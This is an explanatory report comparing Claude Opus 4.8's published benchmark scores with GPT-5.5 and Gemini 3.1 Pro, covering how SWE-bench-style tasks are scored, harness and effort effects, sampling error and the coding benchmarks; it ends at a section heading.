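# Claude Opus 4.8 benchmark results against GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro

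## The three models and how a benchmark score is produced

Claude Opus 4.8 is a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to write prose and computer code. The American company Anthropic released it on 28 May 2026 and published its scores on many benchmarks the same day. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Anthropic compared the scores with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Opus 4.8 came out ahead on most of the tests for which Anthropic had a rival's score. How far that ranking holds depends a good deal on how each score was produced, and different models' scores on the same benchmark are often produced in different ways.

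Opus 4.8 replaced Opus 4.7 at the same price, and Anthropic's launch post called it a "modest but tangible improvement." It was the best model Anthropic offered to everyone at the time, but a handful of partners had access to a stronger one, Claude Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 4.8* attributes the limited access to security concerns. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 ranks it below Mythos overall. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, giving its test results and settings.

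OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 in *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) on 23 April 2026, five weeks before Opus 4.8 came out. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro as a preview on 19 February, fourteen weeks before Opus 4.8; SiliconANGLE's *Google introduces Gemini 3.1 Pro model for advanced reasoning tasks* (2026) and Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* agree on the date. Google then released Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May, and Willison (2026) noted in *Gemini 3.5 Flash* that it went straight to general release without a preview. According to Android Authority's *Gemini 3.5 Flash is here* (2026), it beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding and agentic benchmarks. Anthropic's comparison table kept Gemini 3.1 Pro in its Google column and added figures for 3.5 Flash in only four rows, so a lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro does not necessarily mean a lead over all of Google's models.

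All three models now have successors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, describes the model as an upgrade to Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 came next. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic launched its current top models on 9 November. According to The Geek's Russian report on the launch, *Anthropic выпустила Claude Fable 5.2 и Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic compares Fable 5.2 with GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon.

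### One task, from issue to verdict

Coding tasks show the scoring process most clearly because a program marks the answers. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) builds such tasks from the public history of open-source projects on GitHub, a website where programmers keep and discuss code. A user files an issue (a bug report or feature request) against a project's repository, the full collection of its files. A developer answers with a pull request, a proposed change to the code. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects and kept the 2,294 that resolved an issue, changed the project's test files, and had at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution*, a survey from November 2026, still describes the method this way and lists several later benchmarks derived from it, including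 SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro.

SWE-bench Pro is a harder version of SWE-bench from the company Scale AI. The paper *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) prints one of the benchmark's 1,865 tasks in full. It comes from Open Library, an Internet Archive project that aims to create a web page for every published book. Open Library's import tool took its book data from Amazon and a database called ISBNdb. When those sources had gaps, the tool added poor entries to the catalogue, some with titles like "Book 978...". The task is to add Google Books as a fallback source.

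The model under test receives this issue, which a person has rewritten for clarity, along with a list of requirements and an interface section. The requirements specify how the code must behave. For example, if Google Books returns more than one match for a book number, the code must log a warning and skip the book. The interface section specifies names, and here it requires a function called `fetch_google_book` in a particular file, taking a particular input. The model also gets the repository as it was just before the developers made their own change, with all the software it needs already installed.

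From here the model works as an agent, using tools such as a command line or browser in a loop until it finishes the task. The model itself only produces text. The software around it during a test, called the harness, supplies the prompt and tools, runs each command, returns the output and enforces the limits. Deng and colleagues used a harness called SWE-Agent, which offers a command line, search tools, a file editor and a submit command, and they stopped each model after 50 turns. Even small rules matter. For example, one editing command works only if the text to replace matches the file exactly and occurs there once, so a model that misquotes a line wastes a turn.

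The limits can affect a score as much as the tools. With the 50-turn cap alone, Deng and colleagues measured 42.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 41.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5. In another run that added a $2 cost limit, Sonnet 4 fell to 17.6% and GPT-5 to 25.9%, which put GPT-5 clearly ahead. The paper gives no other difference between the two runs. Deng and colleagues also tried a second harness, Agentless, but set it aside because it handled edits across several files poorly and so produced low scores. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the general point that an agent test measures "the harness and the model working together".

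The agent submits when it considers the job done or gets stuck. The harness then applies the agent's edits to the repository and runs the verifier, the set of tests that decides whether the solution passes. These tests come from the version of the repository after the developers' change, so the agent has not seen the new ones. Some tests failed on the old code and must now pass, which shows that the feature works. Others passed before and must still pass, which shows that the agent has broken nothing else. There is no partial credit. If a test covers the case of a book with two matches, an agent that builds the whole Google Books fallback but mishandles only that case scores zero, the same as an agent that changed nothing.

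The reference solution, also called the gold patch, is the developers' original fix. It shows beforehand that the verifier accepts at least one answer, but has no direct part in the marking. A model may solve the problem differently, and because the tests were developed alongside one particular solution, they may reject correct code. This happens if they call a function by a name that the agent had no way to guess. Rejecting a correct solution is called a false negative, and accepting a wrong one is a false positive.

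The requirements and the interface are there to prevent false negatives. When Deng and colleagues removed them under the $2 limit, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attribute the drop to false negatives. That is probably right for much of it, but a vaguer brief also makes the task itself harder, and the scores alone don't show how much each effect contributed.

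### From verdicts to a percentage

The same model may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so developers run each task several times. Anthropic averaged most Opus 4.8 results over five trials. If a model solves a task in three of five attempts, the task contributes 0.6, and the benchmark score is the mean of these fractions over all tasks. This score is usually called pass@1, the share of tasks solved on a single attempt, often averaged over several attempts.

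If a model solves a given task 75% of the time, its pass@1, the chance of success in one attempt, is 75%. Its pass@3, the chance of at least one success in three attempts, is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. The chance that all three attempts succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%, and Anthropic recommends this stricter measure for products that users expect to work every time. All three figures describe the same model, so a reader who does not know which one a table shows can be badly misled.

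Repeating attempts reduces the effect of luck on a score, but it does not add tasks. Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, has 89 tasks, so each is worth 1.1 percentage points. The public part of SWE-bench Pro has 731, so each is worth 0.14 points. A two-point lead therefore amounts to about two tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and about fifteen on SWE-bench Pro.

Scores also depend on the effort level, a setting for how much a Claude model reasons before it answers. Opus 4.8 runs at high effort by default, with "extra" (also called extra-high) and "max" above that. Most of the scores in its system card come from max, which users have to select and which uses more tokens, the chunks of text that developers charge for. OpenAI's models have a similar control. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 at extra-high in a research environment, and says the output may differ slightly from ChatGPT's. In the cost-limited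 run by Deng and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 23.3% at medium effort and 25.9% at high. The gap might well have been wider without a cost limit, since longer reasoning uses up a budget faster.

All of this assumes that the model was not trained on the task or its answer. When it was, the result is called contamination, and public code is an obvious source. The Open Library fix, for example, is in a public repository, where any web crawler can collect it. Deng and colleagues tried to prevent contamination in two ways. They bought private code from start-ups, and they drew their public tasks only from projects under copyleft licences, reasoning that AI companies would keep such code out of commercial training data. These licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms, but they are only a deterrent, since a crawler can still read the files.

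The second is more robust. The best models scored under 20% on the private tasks. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of navigating company code, but models that had memorised public code would also score lower on private tasks than on public ones. The gap between public and private scores alone does not show which explanation is right.

### Four origins of a published score

Benchmark scores most commonly come from the developer's own runs. Anthropic produced most of the Opus 4.8 results itself, choosing the harness, effort level and number of trials. A developer knows best how to get good results from its model, so its scores are a fair guide to what the model can do under good conditions. But it also has an incentive to look for those conditions, and it decides which tests to publish. OpenAI's tables for GPT-5.5, for example, include several internal tests on which no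 rival model has a score.

Developers usually copy their competitors' scores from published sources. Anthropic took the numbers for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from the developers' own system cards or from benchmark leaderboards. For example, the 80.6% it gives for Gemini 3.1 Pro on SWE-bench Verified is the number that TechInformed reported from Google's model card in February. One row may therefore compare Opus 4.8 at max effort in Anthropic's harness, GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort in OpenAI's, and Gemini 3.1 Pro under whatever settings Google chose. The gap between two such scores is partly due to the different harnesses, and changing a cost limit alone was enough to reverse the order of Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. Copying also leaves out some results. Anthropic's table has no GPT-5.5 score for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, although OpenAI had published one.

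An outside evaluator can test every model under the same conditions. *SWE-rebench* (2025) describes a strict version in which one team runs all the models in the same minimal harness, with identical prompts and the same limit on how much text a model can take in, and keeps adding new tasks to limit contamination. The harness leaves out function calling, a built-in way of issuing commands, because only some of the models support it. Using the same setup for every model is fair in one sense, but it is unfair to models trained to work through function calls, which have to do without them. Outside evaluators do not always hold effort constant either. Mercor's *Claude Opus 4.8 tops APEX-SWE, places 2nd on APEX-Agents* labels its coding result for Opus 4.8 "High", while its comparison with Opus 4.7 on the second test uses "Max".

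In practice the first three origins mix. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, Anthropic reports a result from the leaderboard of Harbor, a third-party testing framework, but Anthropic set the effort level. OpenAI credits its figures for MCP Atlas, a test of tool use, to Scale AI, and the same figures for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro appear in Anthropic's table a month later. Sometimes an outside run confirms a developer's result. A footnote on Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* page gives two results for Opus 5 on the later Terminal-Bench 4.0, 51.8% on the public leaderboard and 52.3% in Anthropic's own set-up, a difference well within chance variation. The same page also includes an outside run whose rules lowered the score. The software company Zapier tested Opus 5.5 on office automation and counted every task that the model's safeguards blocked as a failure, whereas in Anthropic's own tests an older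 Claude model took over such tasks.

Customer reports are the least controlled evidence. Both launch posts quote early testers, but most of the quotations are praise with no set of tasks or scoring rule. The best come close to an experiment. Dan Shipper, who runs the company Every, had spent days on a fault in a newly launched app before one of his best engineers rewrote part of it. OpenAI reports that Shipper then gave the broken version to GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 to see whether either would produce the same kind of rewrite, and only GPT-5.5 did. The test is realistic and has a known answer, but it is a single task, Shipper judged the result himself, and OpenAI chose it for publication.

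## The scores Anthropic published and who led on each test

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 summarises the model's capabilities in a 20-row table. Fourteen rows include a score for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or both. The standard settings for Opus 4.8 were max effort, default sampling and five trials. Exceptions include Terminal-Bench 2.1, where it ran at high effort, and GPQA Diamond, where Anthropic averaged 25 trials.

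Each developer tested its own model on nine of the fourteen rows. On each of the other five, a single outside organisation scored all three models. These organisations were Harbor, Scale AI, Zapier, and the evaluation companies Vals AI and Artificial Analysis. SWE-bench Multilingual also appears below, although Anthropic gives no rival model's score for it.

| Test | What the model does | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Who ran it |
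|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | fixes issues in Python projects | 88.6 | – | 80.6 | each developer |
| SWE-bench Pro | makes larger changes to code | 69.2 | 58.6 | 54.2 | each developer |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | fixes issues in nine programming languages | 84.4 | – | – | Anthropic |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | works at a command line | 74.6 | 78.2 | 70.3 | Harbor |
| BrowseComp, single agent | finds obscure facts on the web | 84.3 | 84.4 | 85.9 | each developer |
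| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | answers expert-level questions | 49.8 | 41.4 | 44.4 | each developer |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | does the same with search and code | 57.9 | 52.2 | 51.4 | each developer |
| OSWorld-Verified | operates a desktop computer | 83.4 | 78.7 | 76.2 | each developer |
| GPQA Diamond | answers graduate-level science questions | 93.6 | – | 94.3 | each developer |
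| Finance Agent v2 | researches company filings | 53.9 | 51.8 | 43.0 | Vals AI |
| GDPval-AA | produces office documents | 1890 | 1769 | 1314 | Artificial Analysis |
| MCP Atlas | combines several software tools | 82.2 | 75.3 | 78.2 | Scale AI |
| AutomationBench | completes business workflows | 15.5 | 12.9 | 9.6 | Zapier |
| GraphWalks BFS, 256K | searches a network in a long text | 85.9 | 73.7 | – | each developer |
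| GraphWalks Parents, 256K | finds a node's parents in such a network | 99.3 | 90.1 | – | each developer |

Most of these scores are percentages of tasks solved. GDPval-AA uses an Elo rating, which is computed from pairwise comparisons. The gap between two models' ratings implies a win rate. GraphWalks uses F1, which combines the share of correct items a model finds with the share of its answers that are correct.

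### The count

Anthropic's table has scores for both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in twelve rows. Opus 4.8 leads in ten of them and trails by 3.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and by 0.1 on single-agent BrowseComp. Twelve rows have scores for both Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Opus 4.8 leads in ten of those and trails by 1.6 points on single-agent BrowseComp and by 0.7 on GPQA Diamond. Ten rows have scores for all three models, and Opus 4.8 comes first in eight.

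Opus 4.8 beats both GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on most tests, even when Anthropic's own runs are excluded. On the five tests that outside organisations ran, it beats GPT-5.5 on four and Gemini 3.1 Pro on all five. On the seven rows where developers tested their own models, it beats GPT-5.5 on six and Gemini 3.1 Pro on five.

Anthropic calls the improvement over Opus 4.7 "modest but tangible", and the table supports that description. Opus 4.8 scores higher than Opus 4.7 on 19 of the 20 rows, all except GPQA Diamond, and the median change on the rows with percentage scores is 3.1 points. Opus 4.7 already led GPT-5.5 on seven of the twelve shared rows, and Opus 4.8 added leads on Finance Agent v2, GDPval-AA and AutomationBench. On Finance Agent v2, a gain of 2.4 points turned a deficit of 0.3 into a lead of 2.1, so small improvements can substantially change the number of wins.

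### Blank cells and absent models

Some scores are blank because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 announcement included no results for SWE-bench Verified or SWE-bench Multilingual, and Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro included none for SWE-bench Multilingual. Opus 4.8 scored 84.4% on SWE-bench Multilingual, up from Opus 4.7's 80.5%, but that score can't be used to rank it against GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

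It is harder to explain why Anthropic left GPT-5.5's GPQA Diamond score blank, since the OpenAI page it cites for GraphWalks includes that score. The missing score is 93.6%, the same as Opus 4.8's, so including it would have added a tie without changing either model's number of wins.

Google's newer model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, matters more to the ranking. It beats Opus 4.8 on two of the four rows where Anthropic prints a score for it, by 57.9% to 53.9% on Finance Agent v2 and 83.6% to 82.2% on MCP Atlas. Flash also leads on Terminal-Bench 2.1, with 76.2% against 74.6% for Opus 4.8, but its score appears in Google's model card and not in Anthropic's table. Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026) says that Google ran this test itself, using the leaderboard's default harness, and took the other models' scores from the public leaderboard. Anthropic may have left the figure out for that reason.

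Opus 4.8's lead on GDPval-AA, one of its largest, is also smaller against Flash. Opus 4.8 is 576 Elo points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro but 234 ahead of Flash, which Google lists at 1,656.

For BrowseComp, Anthropic gives both a single-agent score and a score of 88.5% for a set-up in which one copy of Opus 4.8 hands out work to others. Using the 88.5% would put Opus 4.8 ahead of both rivals and raise each count to eleven of twelve. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which costs six times as much per token as GPT-5.5, scored 90.1%. Comparing Anthropic's costlier set-up with OpenAI's standard model would be unfair, so the single-agent score is the better one to count.

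On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, Opus 4.8 scored 57.9%, slightly below the 58.7% OpenAI had already listed for GPT-5.4 Pro. The Decoder's *Anthropic ships Claude Opus 4.8 as a "modest but tangible improvement"* nonetheless calls Opus 4.8's results on the exam the highest in the field.

Anthropic's capabilities chapter also leaves out ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. In OpenAI's April table, GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 by 85.0% to 75.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and by 35.4% to 22.9% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The published scores for Opus 4.8 do not show whether it closed these gaps.

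Anthropic's summary table also omits some results that favour Opus 4.8. On the longest GraphWalks problems, Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.5 by more than 20 points on both tasks. Anthropic reports these results later in the system card and explains that outsiders cannot reproduce them because the problems exceed the limit of its public service.

### The shorter chart in the announcement

Anthropic's launch post has a shorter comparison chart and refers readers to the system card for the rest. Hindustan Times' *Claude Opus 4.8 vs GPT 5.5 vs Gemini 3.1 Pro* lists seven results from that chart: SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.1, Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools, OSWorld-Verified, GDPval-AA and the financial analysis test.

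On those seven tests, Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.5 six times and Gemini 3.1 Pro every time. The list includes Terminal-Bench, Opus 4.8's clearest loss to GPT-5.5, but omits BrowseComp and GPQA Diamond, the two tests on which Opus 4.8 trails Gemini 3.1 Pro in the full table. A reader who saw only these rows would think that Gemini 3.1 Pro lost every test. Hindustan Times also writes that Opus 4.8 "topped" financial analysis, which is true against GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but not against Gemini 3.5 Flash.

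### How large the sampling error is

A benchmark contains only some of the tasks its makers could have chosen, so another set of the same kind and size would give a somewhat different score. The standard error estimates the typical size of that difference. If a model solves a share p of n independent tasks, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n).

For SWE-bench Pro, the number of tasks (n) depends on which part of the benchmark Anthropic used, which the system card does not specify. Anthropic almost certainly used the public set of 731 tasks. OpenAI and Google both list Opus 4.7's score of 64.3% under "SWE-Bench Pro (Public)", and Anthropic reports the same score in its own table, beside 69.2% for Opus 4.8. Deng and colleagues also explain that Scale AI keeps the other two sets private, so Anthropic could not simply have downloaded them.

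With p = 0.692 and n = 731, the standard error for Opus 4.8 is 1.7 points, compared with 1.8 for GPT-5.5. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(1.7² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points. The lead is 10.6 points, more than four times that standard error. Statisticians conventionally treat a difference of about two standard errors as significant, because chance alone would produce one that large only about 5% of the time.

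The same calculation works for every row that has a pass-or-fail score and a task count in the system card. The number after each ± sign is one standard error of the difference, in points.

| Test | Tasks | Standard error, Opus 4.8 | Lead over GPT-5.5 | Lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 1.7 | +10.6 ± 2.5 | +15.0 ± 2.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 1.4 | – | +8.0 ± 2.3 |
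| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 2.1 | – | – |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 4.6 | −3.6 ± 6.4 | +4.3 ± 6.7 |
| BrowseComp, single agent | 1,266 | 1.0 | −0.1 ± 1.4 | −1.6 ± 1.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 2,500 | 1.0 | +8.4 ± 1.4 | +5.4 ± 1.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 2,500 | 1.0 | +5.7 ± 1.4 | +6.5 ± 1.4 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 361 | 2.0 | +4.7 ± 2.9 | +7.2 ± 3.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 1.7 | – | −0.7 ± 2.4 |

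Eight of Opus 4.8's ten leads exceed two standard errors. The exceptions are its leads over GPT-5.5 on OSWorld-Verified and over Gemini 3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench. None of its four deficits, which are on Terminal-Bench, BrowseComp and GPQA Diamond, comes close to two standard errors, so by this rough test they are indistinguishable from ties.

Making fourteen comparisons also raises the odds that at least one lead is due to chance. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, argues that rankings of several models need a correction for this. A simple correction divides the 5% risk among the fourteen comparisons, which raises the threshold from two standard errors to about 2.9. Seven of the eight leads still meet that threshold, but Opus 4.8's OSWorld lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 2.4 standard errors, does not.

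Anthropic gives no task count for Finance Agent v2, MCP Atlas or AutomationBench, but the same formula can estimate how many tasks would make each lead over GPT-5.5 equal two standard errors. The answer is about 4,300 for the 2.1-point lead on Finance Agent v2, about 1,400 for the 2.6-point lead on AutomationBench, and about 270 for the 6.9-point lead on MCP Atlas. The Finance Agent lead is therefore probably too small to mean much by itself.

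On GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis (2026) puts Opus 4.8's implied win rate against GPT-5.5 at about 67%, based on a gap of 121 Elo points (1/(1 + 10^(−121/400)) = 0.667). If this rate came from one direct comparison on each of the test's 220 tasks, its standard error would be about 3.2 percentage points, and 67% would be far above 50%. This is only a rough guide, because the ratings also draw on comparisons with other models.

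For GraphWalks, Anthropic's changes to the test are probably a bigger concern than sampling error. Anthropic gave full marks for correctly returning an empty list, which earned zero under the published rule, and reworded one prompt. If OpenAI used the original version, some of the lead may come from these changes.

### Why the true error may be smaller, or larger

The formula treats each task as a single pass or fail. Averaging several attempts, as Anthropic did, lowers the error, though often by less than expected.

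Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 averaged 59.9% over three trials of Toolathlon, a 108-task test of tool use. It solved 48.1% of tasks in all three trials and 67.6% in at least one. These figures imply 52 tasks with three successes, 17 with two, 4 with one and 35 with none. The standard error of the average is 4.7 points by the simple formula and 4.3 when calculated from the spread of the per-task averages. The reduction is small because Opus 4.8 solved most tasks either every time or never, and repeating those tasks adds little information.

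Testing two models on the same tasks usually reduces the uncertainty in the gap between their scores. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 worked on the same SWE-bench Pro tasks, and strong models often fail the same ones. If the benchmark contains many hard tasks, both scores fall and the gap changes less. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results, the standard error of the SWE-bench Pro difference would drop from 2.5 points to 1.8.

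*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends that developers publish these paired differences, their standard errors and the correlations between models. Anthropic's summary table includes none of them, and calculating them requires each model's result on each task. The omission matters most for close results such as the OSWorld lead over GPT-5.5, which is 1.6 standard errors but might well exceed two in a paired analysis.

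The formula understates the error because it assumes that tasks are independent. The public SWE-bench Pro tasks come from only 11 repositories, and Scale Labs says each contributes 50 to more than 100 tasks. A model that handles one project's code well will tend to do better on many of that project's tasks. The paper on *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing test results, reports that accounting for such related results can more than triple the standard error.

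Suppose the difference between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 has a correlation of just 0.05 among tasks from the same repository. With about 66 tasks per repository, the standard error would roughly double, from 2.5 to 5.2 points, and the 10.6-point lead would be just over two standard errors. That would make it less certain how far the result extends to other software projects, but it wouldn't change who scored higher on these 731 tasks.

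Anthropic gives margins of error elsewhere in the system card. On DeepSearchQA, a 900-task web research test, Opus 4.8 answered 84.8% of tasks fully correctly, plus or minus 2.4 points. That margin is almost exactly two standard errors by the simple formula. The DeepSearchQA comparison includes only Claude models. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic later published a standard error of 2.6 points with its headline score on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

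Differences in test set-up can change scores by as much as the leads between models, and margins of error don't account for them. Opus 4.7 originally scored 78.0% on OSWorld-Verified, slightly below GPT-5.5's 78.7%. After Anthropic fixed a fault in its zoom tool, allowed longer outputs and reran the test, the same model scored 82.8%. That gain of 4.8 points is slightly larger than Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 on the test.

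## SWE-bench Pro, Verified and Multilingual: what Anthropic's runs show

Only two coding tests in Anthropic's summary table have scores for both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead on Terminal-Bench 2.1, so the main evidence that Opus 4.8 is the better programmer is its 10.6-point lead on SWE-bench Pro. SWE-bench Verified adds a comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and SWE-bench Multilingual compares Opus 4.8 only with Opus 4.7. All three SWE-bench tests involve changing a real software project, but their tasks are very different.

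### The two sets of tests

All three benchmarks mark solutions the same way as the Open Library task. Tests that failed on the old code are called fail-to-pass tests, and tests that already passed are called pass-to-pass tests.

Jimenez and colleagues found that the median task in the original SWE-bench had 51 tests for existing features, but 60% of tasks had only one fail-to-pass test to check the new behaviour. That single test may accept a wrong solution or require a detail that the issue never mentioned.

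In the first tests on these tasks, in 2023, Jimenez and colleagues gave each model the issue and some files found by a text search, and the model had to write a fix without running anything. The best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. Part of the problem was the search, which in one setting found none of the necessary files for almost half the tasks. But even with exactly the right files, Claude 2 solved only 4.8%.

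### Verified: small fixes in Python

SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 Python tasks from the original benchmark. According to *SWE-bench Verified* by Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own model evaluations, 93 software developers screened the tasks, with three people checking each one for a clearly described issue and suitable tests. Epoch AI still estimates that 5–10% of the tasks contain errors and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

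Deng and colleagues counted 161 tasks that need changes to only one or two lines. These tasks still aren't trivial, because the model has to find the right lines in a large project. Projects in the original SWE-bench average 438,000 lines of code.

Developers have not always run all 500 Verified tasks. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for an older Claude model, though Anthropic later fixed the remaining tasks and now runs the full set. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its machines. It expects this to change scores very little and calculates that the difference could be at most 3.2 points, which is less than Opus 4.8's 8.0-point lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro.

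### Pro: larger changes, with a detailed brief

Deng and colleagues excluded every change of fewer than ten lines from SWE-bench Pro. Its reference solutions average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files, compared with 32.8 lines across 1.7 files in the original SWE-bench. The tasks cover Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript, and come from business applications, consumer software and developer tools.

To find tasks, Deng and colleagues searched each project's history for pairs of consecutive versions in which the later one fixed a bug or added a feature. They separated out the changes to test files and used the remaining changes as the reference solution. Engineers then built a working copy of each project by hand and ran the tests on the reference solution several times, discarding tasks whose results varied. Reviewers also read the fail-to-pass tests and removed any that were irrelevant to the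 task or too broad. Tasks left with no such tests were discarded.

The people who wrote the requirements for each task based them partly on the tests. If a test checks for an exact error message, for example, the requirements include it. This helps prevent correct solutions from failing, but it also removes a good part of a programmer's job. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark measures how well a model carries out a detailed specification, not how well it works out what a vague request means.

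Besides the public set of 731 tasks, SWE-bench Pro has two private sets. The held-out set has 858 similar tasks from 12 other projects. Scale AI is saving it to check for overfitting later, because a model that does much better on the public set than on the held-out set has probably adapted to the public tasks. The commercial set has 276 tasks from 18 start-up codebases.

The commercial results give some reason for caution about rankings from the public set. Without a cost limit, Claude Sonnet 4 was just ahead of GPT-5 on the public tasks, but on the commercial tasks it scored 9.1% and GPT-5 scored 15.7%. The private code may not be the cause, because a $2 limit also put GPT-5 ahead on the public tasks, and the paper does not state whether the commercial runs had that limit. Anthropic gives no commercial or held-out score for Opus 4.8, so its 69.2% is only weak evidence of how it performs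 on private code.

### Multilingual: nine languages and no Python

SWE-bench Multilingual applies the same format to 300 hand-picked tasks. According to *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on an AI model for science, they come from 42 projects in C, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript, PHP, Ruby and Rust. None are in Python, so the test doesn't overlap with Verified. It averages about seven tasks per project, compared with 66 in Pro's public set, so a model gains much less from being good at one codebase.

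### Why one upgrade gave 4.9 points and 1.0 point

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gain over Opus 4.7 | Share of Opus 4.7's failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 69.2 | 64.3 | 58.6 | 54.2 | 4.9 | 14% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88.6 | 87.6 | – | 80.6 | 1.0 | 8% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 84.4 | 80.5 | – | – | 3.9 | 20% |

The last column divides the gain by the percentage of tasks that Opus 4.7 failed. Opus 4.7 failed 35.7% of the tasks on Pro but 12.4% on Verified, so there was much less room for improvement on Verified. A gain of 4.9 points there would have required cutting failures by 40%.

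If Opus 4.8 had eliminated the same share of failures on both tests, it would have gained about 1.7 points on Verified. It gained 1.0, and the 0.7-point shortfall is three or four tasks, well within sampling error. Most of the difference between the 4.9-point and 1.0-point gains therefore comes from the different starting points.

Anthropic also used an internal harness to run a fourth variant, SWE-bench Multimodal, which adds screenshots and design sketches to the issues. Opus 4.8 scored 38.4%, up from 34.5% for Opus 4.7. The gain was 3.9 points, the same as on Multilingual, but comparing points can be misleading because Opus 4.8 removed only 6% of Opus 4.7's failures on Multimodal, compared with 20% on Multilingual.

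The scores don't show what kind of programming improved in Opus 4.8, such as work in languages other than Python or large changes. The differences between its gains on the three benchmarks are small, and the order of those gains was different for the previous upgrade. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview gives Opus 4.6 scores of 53.4% on Pro, 80.8% on Verified and 77.8% on Multilingual. Going from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 removed 35% of the failures on Verified, 23% on Pro and 12% on Multilingual, which is the reverse of the order for Opus 4.8.

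Faulty tasks also complicate the comparison. The low end of Epoch AI's estimate is that 5% of Verified's tasks are impossible to pass. At that rate, Opus 4.8 would have removed about 14% of the failures it could have removed, the same share as on Pro. But Pro has broken tasks too, and correcting for them would raise Pro's figure.

Opus 4.8 leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by more points on SWE-bench Pro (15.0) than on Verified (8.0), but it cuts failures by a larger proportion on Verified. It fails 41% fewer tasks than Gemini on Verified and 33% fewer on SWE-bench Pro. It also fails 26% fewer tasks than GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Pro.

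### Could the harness explain the lead over GPT-5.5?

Each developer ran SWE-bench Pro on its own model, and the harness can greatly affect the results. In Deng and colleagues' cost-limited run, GPT-5 failed 541 tasks, and in 394 of them it never submitted a solution. An AI judge attributed nearly all of those 394 failures to tool misuse, which may partly reflect a poor fit between the model and the harness.

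The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* tests this with slightly older models. GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% in Terminus-2, a harness that offers only a command line, and 54.7% in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding tool. OpenAI had reported 57.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in Terminus-2, higher than the 53.4% Anthropic had reported. GPT-5.4 leads by 4.3 points on the developers' figures, but Opus 4.6 leads by 6.2 points when both models use Terminus-2.

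That 10.5-point swing is about as large as Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5. Because it went in Claude's favour, it gives no reason to think that the lead would disappear in a shared harness. It doesn't show that the lead would grow either, because Terminus-2 seems to suit OpenAI's models badly. The gap was even larger for GPT-5.4 mini, which scored 38.3% in Terminus-2 and 50.7% in Codex CLI.

The blogger ddxgz objected to the same comparison for Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's current model, arguing in *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* that its 5.7-point margin over GPT-5.5 was "NOT real". The scores are not directly comparable, so the size of the margin is uncertain, but it isn't necessarily zero. Opus 4.8's margin is almost twice as large.

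### Effort: the lowest setting matches Opus 4.7's best

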